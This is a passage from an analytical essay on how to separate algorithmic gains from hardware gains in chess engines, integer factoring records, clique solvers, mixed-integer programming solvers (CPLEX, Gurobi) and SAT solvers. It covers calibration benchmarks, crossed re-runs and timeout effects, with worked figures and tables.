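The size of each can be worked out from the published ratings. CCRL (2009) rated Rybka 3 at 3,232 and the older Rybka 2.2n2 at 3,110, both in 64-bit versions on four processors, so the program's improvement was worth about 122 points on that list. A later edition of the SSDF list, reproduced by ChessBase, rated Deep Rybka 3 at 3,227 on the new computer and Rybka 2.3.1 at 2,925 on the Athlon, a gap of 302 points. Subtracting 122 from 302 leaves 180 points for the computer.

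The same edition has better evidence than a comparison between lists, because the SSDF went back and tested Deep Rybka 3 on the old Athlon, where it rated 3,066. The SAT tables lack this kind of crossed measurement. Deep Rybka 3 was 141 points stronger than Rybka 2.3.1 on the same Athlon, and 161 points stronger on the new computer than on the old one, which together make up the 302 points.

| Method | Points from the program | Points from the computer |
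|---|---|---|
| Rybka's gain on the unchanged CCRL hardware, remainder to the computer | 122 | 180 |
| Average SSDF gain, remainder to the program | 182 | 120 |
| Deep Rybka 3 on both computers | 141 | 161 |

The three splits differ less than they appear to. Deep Rybka 3 had played only 190 games on the Athlon, so its rating there had a margin of about 50 points either way. With the margin on the other computer included, the 161-point gain is uncertain by about 60 points. CCRL's comparison also uses a slightly different predecessor. Each contribution is still above 100 points under all three methods, so neither the program nor the computer alone can account for the jump.

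The gain from the new computer may not have been the same for every program. Four programs appear on both machines in the SSDF's top twenty, though some ran as a multiprocessor edition on the new one. Junior 10.1 gained 124 points, Deep Shredder 11 gained 130, Deep Rybka 3 gained 161 and Fritz 11 gained 166. A program that divides its search well among four cores should gain more, which would be a machine-program interaction of the kind described for SAT solvers. But most of these differences have error margins of about 40 points or more, so chance could produce the whole spread. A result for Rybka 2.3.1 on the new computer would be the most useful comparison, but the top twenty doesn't include one.

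The choice between these figures affects the estimated gain from a faster processor. Grace started with the average gain of 120 points and made deductions for the 64-bit system and for the extra cores, at 30 to 60 points per doubling, which left 0 to 30 points. The same deductions from Deep Rybka 3's gain of 161 would leave 11 to 71 points, a range that includes the forum figure of 60. The new processor also did more work in each clock cycle, so it was not exactly twice as fast per core.

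#### How the SSDF joined the two computers

Ratings on two computers are comparable only if programs on one have played programs on the other. In *SSDF results on a Quad 6600*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, Vinvin collected results of such matches. For example, Shredder 8 on the new computer beat Fritz 9 on the Athlon by 26 to 14, a score of 65%, which corresponds to a lead of about 108 rating points. Fritz 9 was already rated 2,803, so this match alone would put Shredder 8 at about 2,911 on the new computer.

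Another member, Norm Pollock, objected that these were "apples against oranges" and that the association should close the old list and start a new one. Tony Thomas replied that a new list without such matches would have no connection to the old one. Pollock may have had a point if the aim was interesting chess, but Thomas was right about measuring progress. Without matches linking them, the two lists could not have been compared, just as Marques-Silva's tables could not have been if they had shared no instances.

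Ratings from the matches still contain measurement error. Vinvin calculated a performance rating of 3,102 for Deep Shredder 11 on the new computer from 120 games against programs on the Athlon. Its rating in the later SSDF list, based on 564 games, was 3,043. The 59-point difference is as large as the forum's figure for the gain from doubling processor speed.

Changes in rating method can also produce jumps. In 2012 the top programs on the CEGT list all dropped by around 200 points. The programs cannot have become weaker, because the old versions were still available. Graham Banks of the CCRL attributed late jumps on the CCRL list to experiments with how it calculated ratings. Grace accepts the 2008 jump as real because it appears on all three lists at once.

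The SSDF named both computers and dated the switch between them, other lists kept their hardware constant when the new program arrived, and several programs ran on both machines. Little comparable information is available for the SAT tables. Comparing Marques-Silva's tables gives at best a ratio between the speeds of two unknown machines.

### Factoring records and their units

Factoring means finding the prime numbers whose product is a given number. This is easy for 15 but extremely hard for numbers with hundreds of digits. The security of the RSA encryption system depends on that difficulty. From 1991 to 2007, a public challenge invited people to factor large numbers. The factoring record rose from numbers of around twenty digits in the 1970s to over 220 digits by the time of Grace's survey, or about 5.5 digits per year.

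These records don't provide a speed-up from which to subtract the hardware trend. Teams could spend as much time as they liked, and the computing time behind the records grew about ten-thousandfold between 1990 and the survey. A 200-digit record could reflect a better algorithm, faster computers, more computers or a longer run.

AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* describes the list behind Grace's data as giving the number of digits, date, solution time and algorithm for each record, with times up to 1999 in MIPS-years. *Factorization of a 512-Bit RSA Modulus*, a paper on the 155-digit number RSA-155, defines one MIPS-year as a year of computing at a sustained one million instructions per second. A fast computer completes more MIPS-years per calendar year than a slow one, so the unit already includes an adjustment for hardware.

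Around 2000 the unit changes to years of computing on a 1 GHz processor. *General Purpose Factoring Records* explains that almost everybody was using Pentium or AMD processors by then, and describes all its times as approximate. Grace treated one GHz-year as 1,000 MIPS-years, which assumes one instruction per clock cycle. She chose that number because it was simple and roughly right, and she had found no estimate to use instead. Her chart dips slightly at the change, so she suggests that a GHz-year is really a little more than 1,000 MIPS-years. But a better algorithm would also make the chart dip, so the dip alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

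The factoring of RSA-155 allows a rough check on the conversion. *Factorization of a 512-bits RSA key using the Number Field Sieve* reports that sieving, its longest stage, took 35.7 years of processor time, or about 8,000 MIPS-years, on about 290 machines with clock speeds from 175 to 500 MHz. If all the machines had run at 175 MHz, the total would be about 6 GHz-years, and each GHz-year would equal about 1,280 MIPS-years. At 500 MHz, each would equal about 450, and at an average speed near the middle of the range, roughly 700. Grace's figure of 1,000 is within these bounds, though this check suggests a somewhat lower value and the dip in her chart suggests a higher one. Either error would be small compared with a ten-thousandfold increase.

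The announcement also shows why it is risky to assume state-of-the-art hardware. Even in a record computation, the participants used whatever machines they could get, and the fastest processors had nearly three times the clock speed of the slowest.

How much of the ten-thousandfold increase came from better hardware depends on how quickly computers improved. If speed doubled every 18 months, computers became about ten thousand times faster over twenty years, enough to explain the whole increase with the same number of machines running for the same time. If speed doubled every two years, they became about a thousand times faster, and teams must also have used ten times as many machine-years. Grace leaves hardware's share unclear, but observes that the growth in computing is close to what Moore's law would predict, so the records approximate the number of digits that people could factor in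 a fixed calendar time, which reflects both hardware and algorithms.

One alternative is to compare how much more work a larger number took with how much more it should have taken using the same algorithm. *Factorization of a 512-Bit RSA Modulus* does this for RSA-155 and the earlier record, RSA-140. A standard formula for the number field sieve, the leading factoring algorithm for such numbers, predicted that RSA-155 would take about seven times as much computing. It took about four times as many MIPS-years. Dividing seven by four gives an algorithmic factor of about 1.75, which the paper attributes mainly to an improved early stage of the method. This calculation doesn't need a hardware trend, but it relies on the formula, which is only approximate for numbers of any particular size.

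### RSA-240 and the same processors

The 240-digit number RSA-240 was factored in December 2019, ten years after the previous record, the 232-digit RSA-768. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the Difficulty of Factorization and Discrete Logarithm*, report that this took about 950 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. Their figures imply that RSA-768 took about 1,500. The larger number therefore took less computing time, but on newer processors, and Boudot and colleagues say that a comparison across those ten years "would have very limited meaning".

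Boudot and colleagues preferred to compare DLP-240, a discrete logarithm problem they had solved alongside RSA-240, with the previous record, DLP-768, which another team had set in 2016. A discrete logarithm is the unknown exponent $x$ in an equation such as $g^x = y$, where the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a large prime. The number field sieve can solve both these problems and factoring problems, and DLP-240 is the same size as RSA-240. Boudot and colleagues happened to have processors identical to those of the earlier team.

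The earlier team had needed about 4,000 core-years for relation collection, the longest stage. When Boudot and colleagues ran their own code on the same kind of processor, they found that DLP-240 would have needed only about 3,100, although the standard formula makes it about 2.25 times as hard. Putting these together gives

$$\text{algorithmic factor} \approx 2.25 \times \frac{4000}{3100} \approx 2.9$$

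This calculation is not in the paper, and it depends on the formula, which the paper calls inaccurate. But the gain is visible without the formula, because the new code did a harder task in about a quarter less time on the same hardware. The gain came from careful choice of parameters and from ideas that specialists had known about for some time.

On the newer processors that the team mainly used, the same stage took 2,400 core-years, so the machine factor per core was 3,100/2,400, or about 1.3. If only the dates and core-years had survived, the total gain, adjusted for difficulty, would be 2.25 times 4,000/2,400, or 3.75. Three years of 18-month doublings would give a machine factor of 4. Dividing by 4 to remove the trend would leave an algorithmic factor of 0.94, even though the software had improved nearly threefold.

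The trend fails here partly because a core-year leaves out the gains from putting more cores on each chip, which made up much of the growth in computing power by the 2010s. The older processor model came out in 2012 with eight cores, and the newer one in 2017 with sixteen. Per chip, the machine factor is therefore about 2.6, still far below the tenfold gain that doubling every 18 months would give over five years. The rule suits the 1990s, the period of the year table, better because the speed of a single processor was rising quickly then.

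Factoring records have grown more slowly since Grace's survey. *Integer Factoring Records* lists RSA-250, from February 2020, as the largest number factored with a general-purpose algorithm. It has 18 more digits than RSA-768, which was factored just over ten years earlier, so the record grew by under 2 digits per year, compared with 5.5 before. Without comparable figures for the computing effort, the slowdown could reflect harder mathematics, slower hardware improvement or less interest in setting records.

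## The case for rescaling times with a calibration program

A researcher who knows which computers produced two records can measure the computers' difference in speed instead of assuming a hardware trend. Running one standard program on both computers gives a machine factor for converting the older solving times to the newer computer.

A measured speed factor can differ greatly from an assumed one. *Comparability*, a talk by the computer scientist David Johnson on making experimental results comparable, lists times for a single program on machines from 1984 to 2008. The program looks for short tours in the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. On an instance with 10,000 cities, it took about 3,600 seconds on the 1984 machine and 0.57 seconds on the 2008 one. The talk also compares the gains between successive machines with the gains expected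 if speed doubled every 18 months.

| Period | Measured machine factor | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 1990 | 11 | 16 |
| 1990 to 1993 | 35 | 4 |
| 1993 to 2000 | 5.4 | 25 |
| 2000 to 2008 | 3.2 | 40 |

These are five particular machines of different kinds, so the middle column is a poor guide to how fast hardware improved in general. But old solving times also come from particular machines. Using the trend to adjust a pair of records from Johnson's 2000 and 2008 machines would have overestimated the machine factor more than twelvefold.

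### How clique researchers rescale times

Rescaling became routine in research on the maximum-clique problem. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair is joined, and the maximum-clique problem is to find the largest clique in a given graph. Like SAT, it can take very long to solve exactly, and researchers compare solvers on a shared collection of instances.

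Prosser (2012), in *Exact Algorithms for Maximum Clique*, describes the procedure. Authors compile dfmax, a standard clique program in the language C, and time it on five benchmark graphs. Another team has published dfmax times for its own machine, so the ratio gives a multiplier for that team's results:

$$\text{rescaled time} = \text{published time} \times \frac{\text{dfmax time on the new machine}}{\text{dfmax time on the old machine}}$$

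The multiplier is the reciprocal of the machine factor. If dfmax runs twice as fast on the new machine, the authors halve the published times and print them beside their own.

Prosser lists six papers from 2002 to 2011 that include times rescaled in this way. Four of them took times from other papers on the list, so an error could pass from one paper to the next if authors copied times that were already rescaled.

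Calibration is quick. Running dfmax on all five graphs took less than 20 seconds on each of Prosser's machines. Authors don't need a rival's code, which may be unavailable or may no longer compile, and they don't have to program the rival's algorithm themselves, perhaps badly. The usual shortcut, comparing clock speeds, is much worse. Two of Prosser's machines run at 2.40 GHz, yet dfmax is 2.4 times as fast on one as on the other.

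Johnson (2001), in *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms*, counts the uncalibrated machine among his "pet peeves". A paper with this fault names its computer but gives later readers no good way to estimate the computer's speed. To allow calibration, he advises authors to run a publicly available benchmark program, using the same compiler as for their own code, and to publish its times on instances of various sizes. He expects an accuracy no better than a factor of two, but thinks that "much better than nothing", since many other things can distort a comparison by as much.

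### The travelling-salesman challenge

Johnson's accuracy estimate came from a large trial of the idea. In 2000, DIMACS, a centre for discrete mathematics and theoretical computer science at Rutgers University, opened a challenge for programs that find short travelling-salesman tours. Fifteen research groups had contributed code by June 2001. *Experimental Analysis of Heuristics for the STSP* (Johnson and McGeoch, 2007) explains that the organisers let people use their own machines because they did not want to exclude anyone unwilling to share source code. They also wanted a record that would still be meaningful once those machines were obsolete.

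Each participant therefore had to run a benchmark program as well, a simple tour-building method called Greedy. The organisers used its times to convert every result to what it would have been on a 500 MHz Alpha processor. Unlike the clique researchers, they did not use one multiplier per machine. For an instance with $n$ cities, they calculated

$$\text{normalised time} = \text{reported time} \times \frac{a_n}{u_n}$$

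where $a_n$ and $u_n$ are Greedy's times for $n$ cities on the Alpha and on the participant's machine. They interpolated for sizes between those of the benchmark runs.

Calibration uses many multipliers because memory slows machines down by different amounts as instances grow. In the benchmark file for a 196 MHz MIPS processor, included in Johnson's talk, a thousand runs on 1,000 cities took 29 seconds and one run on a million cities took 480 seconds. Both process a million cities in total, and the number of basic operations per city should only double between the two sizes, so each operation took about eight times as long on the large instance. Most of the extra time was probably spent waiting for data that no longer fit in the cache. A machine with a different cache slows down at a different size, and DIMACS's *Results Page* notes that the fastest machines on small instances are not always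 the fastest on large ones.

Timing a thousand runs together also avoids a rounding problem that affects the SAT tables. Greedy needs only a few hundredths of a second for 1,000 cities, and the operating systems reported time in steps of 0.01 seconds, so a ratio of two single runs would have been mostly rounding error.

The organisers then checked their method on two machines they could use directly. DIMACS's *Ratios of Predicted Time on 500 Mhz Alpha to Actual Time* divides each predicted time by the measured one, so a perfect prediction gives 1. For a program using the Lin-Kernighan method, which improves a tour by exchanging links, the ratios for predictions from the MIPS machine range from 0.54 to 1.92. The errors vary systematically with the number of cities. When cities are scattered uniformly, the predictions are 24% to 53% too long at 1,000 cities and 36% too short at a million. Johnson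 and McGeoch suggest this is because Lin-Kernighan needs much more memory than Greedy and the MIPS machine has a larger second-level cache than the Alpha.

Calibrating with Greedy can fail even for Greedy itself if the instances differ. When an instance is a table of distances instead of a list of coordinates, the predicted time is only about half the actual time, apparently because the table takes up more memory.

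DIMACS concludes that a factor of two between normalised times may mean nothing. Johnson and McGeoch want a difference of about a factor of ten before drawing firm conclusions about methods rather than particular programs, because two people can implement the same method with very different skill. For example, Prosser rewrote a few lines of his own basic clique program without changing the algorithm, which typically made it 50% faster.

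### Prosser's test

The DIMACS organisers used multipliers that varied with instance size, and their conversions were accurate to within about a factor of two. The clique researchers used one multiplier per machine, and Prosser tested whether that was safe. He used three machines, which he calls Cyprus, Fais and Daleview, and treated Cyprus as the machine to which an author would convert other people's times.

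| Machine | Processor | Clock | Cache | Java version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Intel Xeon E5620 | 2.40 GHz | 12,288 KB | 1.6.0_07 |
| Fais | Intel Xeon (older model) | 2.40 GHz | 512 KB | 1.5.0_06 |
| Daleview | Intel Atom N280 | 1.66 GHz | 512 KB | 1.6.0_18 |

He first calibrated them in the usual way. Following an earlier paper, he dropped the two smallest of the five benchmark graphs because their times were too short to trust. On the other three, dfmax took 7.31 seconds in total on Cyprus, 17.70 on Fais and 14.48 on Daleview. These totals give multipliers of 0.41 for Fais and 0.50 for Daleview.

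Prosser then ran two clique solvers he had written in Java, MCSa and BBMC, on 19 standard instances. He chose instances that took MCSa between one second and two minutes on Fais. Because he ran both solvers on all three machines, he could compare the dfmax multipliers with the true ones. For total time, the true multipliers for MCSa were 0.21 on Fais and 0.23 on Daleview, about half of what the calibration gave. For BBMC they were 0.13 and 0.11.

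The errors on single instances could be larger. BBMC took 54.8 seconds to solve the instance san1000 on Daleview. Multiplying by 0.50 predicts 27.4 seconds on Cyprus, but BBMC took 5.9 seconds there. An author who relied on the prediction and had a new solver that took 12 seconds on Cyprus would report that it was more than twice as fast as BBMC, when it was about half as fast.

Calibration could mislead a historian who had only some of these times. Suppose the only surviving records for san1000 were 54.8 seconds from Daleview and, some years later, 5.9 seconds from Cyprus. Dividing the total speed-up of 9.2 by the machine factor of 2 that dfmax gives would leave an algorithmic factor of 4.6, but the correct factor is 1 because both records come from the same solver.

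The multiplier predicted from dfmax was too large in 75 of Prosser's 76 comparisons, which covered two solvers, two machines to convert from and 19 instances. In the remaining case, the prediction was 0.50 and the true multiplier was 0.51. The calibration made the slower machines look faster than they were for these solvers. Times rescaled from them to Cyprus were therefore too long, which makes any newer solver compared with them look better than it should.

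The true multiplier also varied between instances. For MCSa on Fais, it ranged from 0.11 on san1000 to 0.40 on two other graphs, an almost fourfold difference for one solver and one pair of machines. In Marques-Silva's tables, the ratio for 1994 was 3.0 on one formula and 5.8 on the other. Prosser studied a different problem, but his results make it more plausible that a single solver on two computers could have produced both ratios.

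### Calibrating C with C

One reply is that dfmax is a C program, so we shouldn't expect it to predict the speed of Java programs. Java programs also depend on a runtime, whose quality can vary between machines without affecting C programs.

The objection has some force, because Fais had an older version of Java than the other two machines, so its multipliers mix the effects of the processor and the runtime. Prosser also tried the runtime's server and client settings, and found that the server setting sometimes doubled a program's speed and sometimes halved it. But the older Java cannot be the whole explanation, because Daleview had a slightly later release of Java than Cyprus, and rescaling by dfmax predicted BBMC's times even less accurately on Daleview.

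Prosser answered the objection more directly by running Cliquer, a clique solver in C by Patric Östergård, on ten instances, mostly easier than those in the Java test. The true multipliers were 0.62 for Fais and 0.26 for Daleview, where dfmax had given 0.41 and 0.50. For Fais, the error is now in the other direction. Rescaled times would be too short, and a researcher who compared Cliquer on Fais with Cliquer on Cyprus would conclude that it had lost about a third of its speed. So no standard correction would fix dfmax's predictions.

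The gap between the two programs' multipliers could come from the choice of graphs, since the calibration uses random graphs and Cliquer ran on a mixture. Prosser ran dfmax on the same ten instances as Cliquer, but stopped it after two minutes on five of them. On the other five, dfmax's multipliers were 0.39 for Fais and 0.43 for Daleview, fairly close to the original 0.41 and 0.50. Cliquer's multipliers on those five graphs, calculated from Prosser's times, are 0.65 and 0.35. With the same language and graphs, the gap for Fais is no smaller, but the gap for Daleview shrinks to about a third of its original size.

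Converting all the totals to machine factors shows how little the four programs have in common:

| Program | Language | Cyprus relative to Fais | Cyprus relative to Daleview | Faster of Fais and Daleview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dfmax (calibration) | C | 2.4 | 2.0 | Daleview |
| Cliquer | C | 1.6 | 3.8 | Fais |
| MCSa | Java | 4.8 | 4.3 | Daleview |
| BBMC | Java | 7.8 | 9.4 | Fais |

At least for clique solvers, a computer has no single speed. The range for Daleview is nearly fivefold, and even the order of the two slower machines depends on the program. Daleview is slightly faster than Fais for dfmax, but Fais is more than twice as fast for Cliquer.

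### When the better solver depends on the machine

MCSa and BBMC make the problem especially clear because they carry out the same search but store sets of vertices differently. MCSa keeps each set as a list, while BBMC uses a string of bits, with one bit for each vertex in the graph. A processor can compare many bits in one operation, so BBMC can test many vertices at once.

On Cyprus, storing sets as bits made BBMC about twice as fast as MCSa, and BBMC was faster on all 19 instances. On Fais, its advantage was rarely more than 50%. On Daleview, which has an Atom processor, BBMC was slower than MCSa on 16 of the 19. Someone who tested the two solvers only on Daleview could reasonably have reported that storing sets as bits was a mistake.

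Word size is probably part of the explanation, although Prosser's experiment does not isolate it. Java's bit sets pack 64 bits into each word. The 32-bit Atom N280 has to handle each word in two halves, while the newer Xeon in Cyprus can handle it in one step.

No single machine factor can account for this reversal. Over the 19 instances, MCSa took 447 seconds on Daleview and BBMC took 475. Rescaling multiplies both totals by the same number, so BBMC remains 6% slower whatever the number is. On Cyprus, the real totals were 103 seconds for MCSa and 50 for BBMC. The algorithmic factor and the machine factor change together:

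$$\frac{\text{BBMC's advantage on Cyprus}}{\text{BBMC's advantage on Daleview}} = \frac{2.04}{0.94} \approx 2.2 \approx \frac{9.4}{4.3} = \frac{\text{machine factor for BBMC}}{\text{machine factor for MCSa}}$$

The two ratios are equal by arithmetic, since both come from the same four times. They measure the machine-solver interaction in the earlier equation for recorded times, and here that interaction is large enough to reverse the ranking.

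Calibration error matters most when the records being compared come from different solvers, as they do in a history of progress. Suppose the old record was MCSa's 447 seconds on Daleview and the new one was BBMC's 50 seconds on Cyprus. The total speed-up is 8.9, and dividing by dfmax's machine factor of 2 gives an algorithmic factor of about 4.4. The real factor was 2.04 on Cyprus and 0.94 on Daleview, so the calibrated estimate is more than twice the larger of these.

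### What the calibration program would need to share

Converting an old solver's time to a new machine requires the machine factor for that solver, so the calibration program has to resemble the solver in whatever affects that factor. Judging from these experiments, that includes the language and runtime, the size of the data relative to the caches, and the mix of operations, such as whether the program works on single vertices or on whole words of bits. The calibration instances should also resemble the ones the old solver ran on, since a larger or differently stored instance can change the factor even for the same program.

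Johnson had anticipated part of this. He asked for benchmark programs with data structures and operations similar to those of the code under study, and he doubted that LINPACK, the standard benchmark in scientific computing, would suit other fields. LINPACK is written in Fortran and consists mostly of highly structured loops of floating-point arithmetic, while the programs that interested Johnson are usually in C or C++ and deal with combinations of objects. LINPACK also has only three computations, which are too few to show how a machine slows down as the data grow. Dfmax fits Johnson's request closely, since it solves the same problem as the clique solvers on the same kind of input, but its predictions were still wrong by a factor of four or more for BBMC on Daleview.

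The calibration program that best matches an old solver is the solver itself. When Prosser used BBMC's own overall multiplier of 0.11 to convert its san1000 time from Daleview, he got 6.0 seconds, against an actual 5.9. This test favors the method, because san1000 was among the instances used to calculate the 0.11. The same calculation is less accurate for MCSa, whose overall multiplier of 0.21 for Fais converts its 94.1 seconds on san1000 to 19.8 seconds on Cyprus, nearly twice the actual 10.5. And if the old solver still runs, there is little reason to rescale its times. Prosser recommends programming a rival's algorithm or obtaining its code, then running it on more than one machine.

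Calibration is still useful when the solver is lost and the gain is large. The worst of Prosser's 76 errors was a factor of about 5.3, which would reduce a 16,400-fold speed-up, such as the one for bf1355-638 between 1994 and 1996, to about 3,100-fold. An error of that size would hide a gain as small as the 1.3-fold improvement between the 2007 and 2009 SAT competitions. The factor of 5.3 comes from only three machines and two solvers, though, so other calibrations could be further off.

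### Records that name no machine

Rescaling requires someone to time the calibration program on the old computer. This may be possible for the 2002 SAT competition, because the organisers described their Pentium III cluster, and a researcher could look for a similar machine or for published benchmark times. For Marques-Silva's two tables, nobody knows which computer to look for, so even a better calibration program would not help.

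A record doesn't need the machine's name if it includes a calibration time. Johnson advises authors to publish benchmark results for the whole combination of machine, operating system and compiler, since readers will eventually forget what any of them was like. If each of Marques-Silva's tables had included the time of a standard program on the same computer, a reader today could estimate the machine factor between the two tables without knowing what either computer was. Only the person who ran the solvers could have added those times.

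## The case for running old and new solvers on one machine

If the old solver still runs, running it and a new solver on the same computer gives the algorithmic factor directly, without an estimate of the machine factor. Grace proposed such re-runs as future work. Supporters of re-runs think no other method really separates better solvers from better hardware, since the others have to assume or borrow a machine factor.

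The gap between two solvers depends on the machine, so a re-run measures it only for the computer used. Measuring the gap on a computer from the old solver's time requires running both solvers on that computer too.

### Successive versions of CPLEX

Much of the evidence comes from mathematical optimisation. A linear program is the problem of finding the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints, where the cost and constraints involve only sums of fixed multiples of the unknown quantities. In a mixed-integer program, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft on a route. This makes the problem much harder, because the solver may have to search through many combinations, as a SAT solver does. Companies pay for fast solvers such as CPLEX, which has numbered versions going back to 1988.

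*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes a re-run of three versions of a solver on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. Each solved the same production-planning linear program, with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Version 1.0, from 1988, took 29.8 days, version 5.0, from 1997, took 1.5 hours, and version 9.0, from 2003, took 59.1 seconds. Version 9.0 was therefore about 43,500 times as fast as version 1.0, and none of that gain comes from hardware. However, this is only one problem, and it is presumably far larger than anything the 1988 version was written for.

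Bixby's main test used 1,852 mixed-integer programs from practical applications. He ran versions from CPLEX 1.2 (1991) to CPLEX 11.0 (2007) with their default settings and a time limit of 30,000 seconds. The speed-ups between successive versions multiply to 29,530-fold, or about 1.9-fold per year. On his chart, he marks two sources of progress, a mature form of the dual simplex method for linear programs in 1994 and a 1998 release that put a backlog of published theory into practice.

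*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites Lodi's direct comparison of the first and last versions on 1,734 mixed-integer programs. The geometric mean of the speed-ups, which averages their logarithms, was 67.9, more than 400 times smaller than Bixby's figure.

The time limit probably explains much of the gap. Lodi also reported that, of 1,852 problems, CPLEX 1.2 solved 15.0% within 30,000 seconds and CPLEX 11.0 solved 67.1% on the same hardware. So for 85% of the problems, we know only that the old version needed more than 30,000 seconds. Averaging these runs in as 30,000 seconds treats a problem that would have taken a year as if it had taken about eight hours. If the average also includes problems on which both versions time out, each one counts as no speed-up.

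Multiplying the speed-ups between neighbouring versions partly avoids this, because two versions of similar speed can often finish the same problems. But the problems on which two early versions differ in speed may not be the ones on which two later versions differ. Suppose the early versions became ten times as fast on one half of the problems and the later versions ten times as fast on the other half. Counting only the half that sped up at each step gives a hundredfold gain overall, although no problem runs more than ten times as fast. Bixby does not explain in his slides how he treated timeouts or which problems he counted at each step, so we can't safely treat 29,530 as the speed-up on a typical problem.

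His choice of problems also raises the figure. He began with a library of 2,791 problems and removed 559 that were too easy, 348 duplicates, and 22 whose linear programs were too hard. Koch and colleagues point out that a higher threshold for "too easy" increases the speed-up, while a shorter time limit reduces it.

Bixby was also selling such software. He co-founded the companies behind CPLEX and its rival Gurobi, and the slides carry Gurobi's copyright. They extend the series by treating Gurobi 1.0 as roughly equal to CPLEX 11.0 and multiplying by another 43.2 for later Gurobi versions, which brings the claimed speedup since 1991 to a factor of over 1.3 million. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent timings, though it does not make Bixby's wrong. Lodi's figures may not be independent, because the identical total of 1,852 problems suggests that they come from the same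 runs.

### Solvers of 2001 and 2020

Koch and colleagues ran old and new solvers from several companies on one eight-core Intel i7-9700K. The old group contained CPLEX 7.0, Xpress 14.10 and, for linear programs only, MOSEK 3, all from 2000 to 2003. The new group contained recent versions of these, plus Gurobi and, for linear programs, COPT. They compared the two groups' virtual best solvers, meaning the fastest solver in each group for each problem.

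The old and new solvers both solved 56 of the 60 linear programs within 24 hours, and the new solvers were about nine times as fast on these. Both solved 105 of the 339 mixed-integer programs, and the new solvers were about 50 times as fast on those, a speedup of 22% per year over twenty years. Koch and colleagues warn that these averages have a very high variance.

To measure the hardware factor, they ran CPLEX 7 on the i7 and on an 870 MHz Pentium III that a colleague gave them access to. The test used 33 problems and CPLEX's barrier method, one of the standard algorithms for linear programs. The i7 was 21 times as fast on average, and the ratio ranged from 16 to nearly 47.

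Their second test used the part of CPLEX that handles flows through networks. Versions 7.0 and 12.10 took the same number of iterations on every instance and showed no measurable difference in speed on the same computer, so this part had apparently not changed in twenty years. On 16 instances, the i7, with its other cores idle, was on average 20 times as fast as the Pentium III. When Koch and colleagues kept the other cores busy, the i7 ran at half the speed, which would make the factor about 10. They used 20 and multiplied it by the algorithmic factors to get total speed-ups of 180 for linear programs and 1,000 for mixed-integer ones.

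This is a better calibration than the clique researchers had, because the calibration program is one of the solvers in the study. But both tests measured linear programs and network flows, so the total of 1,000 depends on the i7 speeding up mixed-integer programs by the same factor. The published times allow a rough check for one mixed-integer program, nw04. The old solvers took 54 seconds on the Pentium III and about 2 seconds on the i7, a machine factor of roughly 27. The new solvers also took about 2 seconds on the i7, so the entire gain on nw04 came from the computer.

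The algorithmic speedup factors also include some gains from hardware. The old solvers used a single core, apart from some barrier methods. The new solvers were run on both one core and eight, and the faster time was used in the comparison. Using eight cores well requires a substantial redesign of the algorithm, so it is reasonable to credit the programmers for this gain, but the new solvers would lose it on a single-core computer.

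#### Problems that the old solvers could not finish

The averages of 9 and 50 leave out what Koch and colleagues consider the main progress. Of the 240 problems in MIPLIB 2017, a public collection, 149 remained unsolved after every old solver had run for 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers finished these in a geometric mean of 104 seconds. Dividing 24 hours by 104 seconds gives about 830, but Koch and colleagues reject this as a speed-up because they chose the 24-hour limit themselves.

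They show how much such choices matter by calculating an overall "speed-up" for MIPLIB 2017 in several ways. Each way sets a time limit and a penalty, which is the time to enter for an unfinished run:

| Time entered for an unfinished run | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The limit itself | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The largest result is 220 times the smallest, even though the solvers, problems and computer are the same throughout. Re-running the solvers on one machine removes the uncertainty about hardware but not about timeouts.

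The unfinished problems also show that faster hardware cannot always replace a better algorithm. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between two and 24 hours, so a computer twelve times as fast would have let them finish only about 14 more problems within two hours. "50 times as fast" is a poor description of what the new solvers can do on the unfinished problems.

The comparison may favour the new solvers. Developers had tuned them on MIPLIB problems, and such collections tend to contain problems that were hard for solvers when the collections were compiled. One of the four authors, Timo Berthold, worked for the company that sells Xpress. But the study compares rival products and reports the cases where nothing improved, which makes it more persuasive than a company's account of its own versions.

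### The time-leap challenge

Bixby ends his slides by comparing a modern solver on a 1991 computer with a 1991 solver on a modern computer. He says the modern solver on the old computer would be about 300 times as fast. He doesn't describe running this test, and he seems to have calculated the figure by dividing the software speedup by the hardware speedup. With a software speedup of 1.3 million, a ratio of 300 implies a hardware speedup of about 4,300.

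Fichte and colleagues carried out this kind of experiment for SAT, inspired by a similar thought experiment of Sebastian Stiller's. "Team SW" was three new solvers on the 1999 Pentium III, and "Team HW" was three old solvers on the 2019 Xeon. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 instances. They also ran the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one, which gives a complete crossed table. The preprint lists these numbers of solved instances:

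| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer | Gain from the new computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 | 3 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 | 23 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 | 56 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 | 82 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 | 92 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 | 118 |

Team SW solved 94 instances on average and Team HW solved 80. Both teams solved 124 if we count every instance that at least one member solved. Fichte and colleagues found no clear winner, but conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware.

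The full table shows why there is no single way to split the gain between hardware and software. Replacing both the old computer and the old solver, Grasp, with a new computer and MapleSat19 raises the count from 73 to 195, a gain of 122. If the computer is replaced first, hardware accounts for 3 of these and software for 119. In the opposite order, software accounts for 4 and hardware for 118. Both splits use correct measurements from a complete experiment.

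The rankings change as well. Among the new solvers, Glucose is the best on the old computer and the worst on the new one, while MapleSat19 is the reverse. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for MapleSat19's weak result on the Pentium III, but suspected that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware. Memory is another possible reason, but when they gave some solvers 1 GB instead of 512 MB, the results changed very little.

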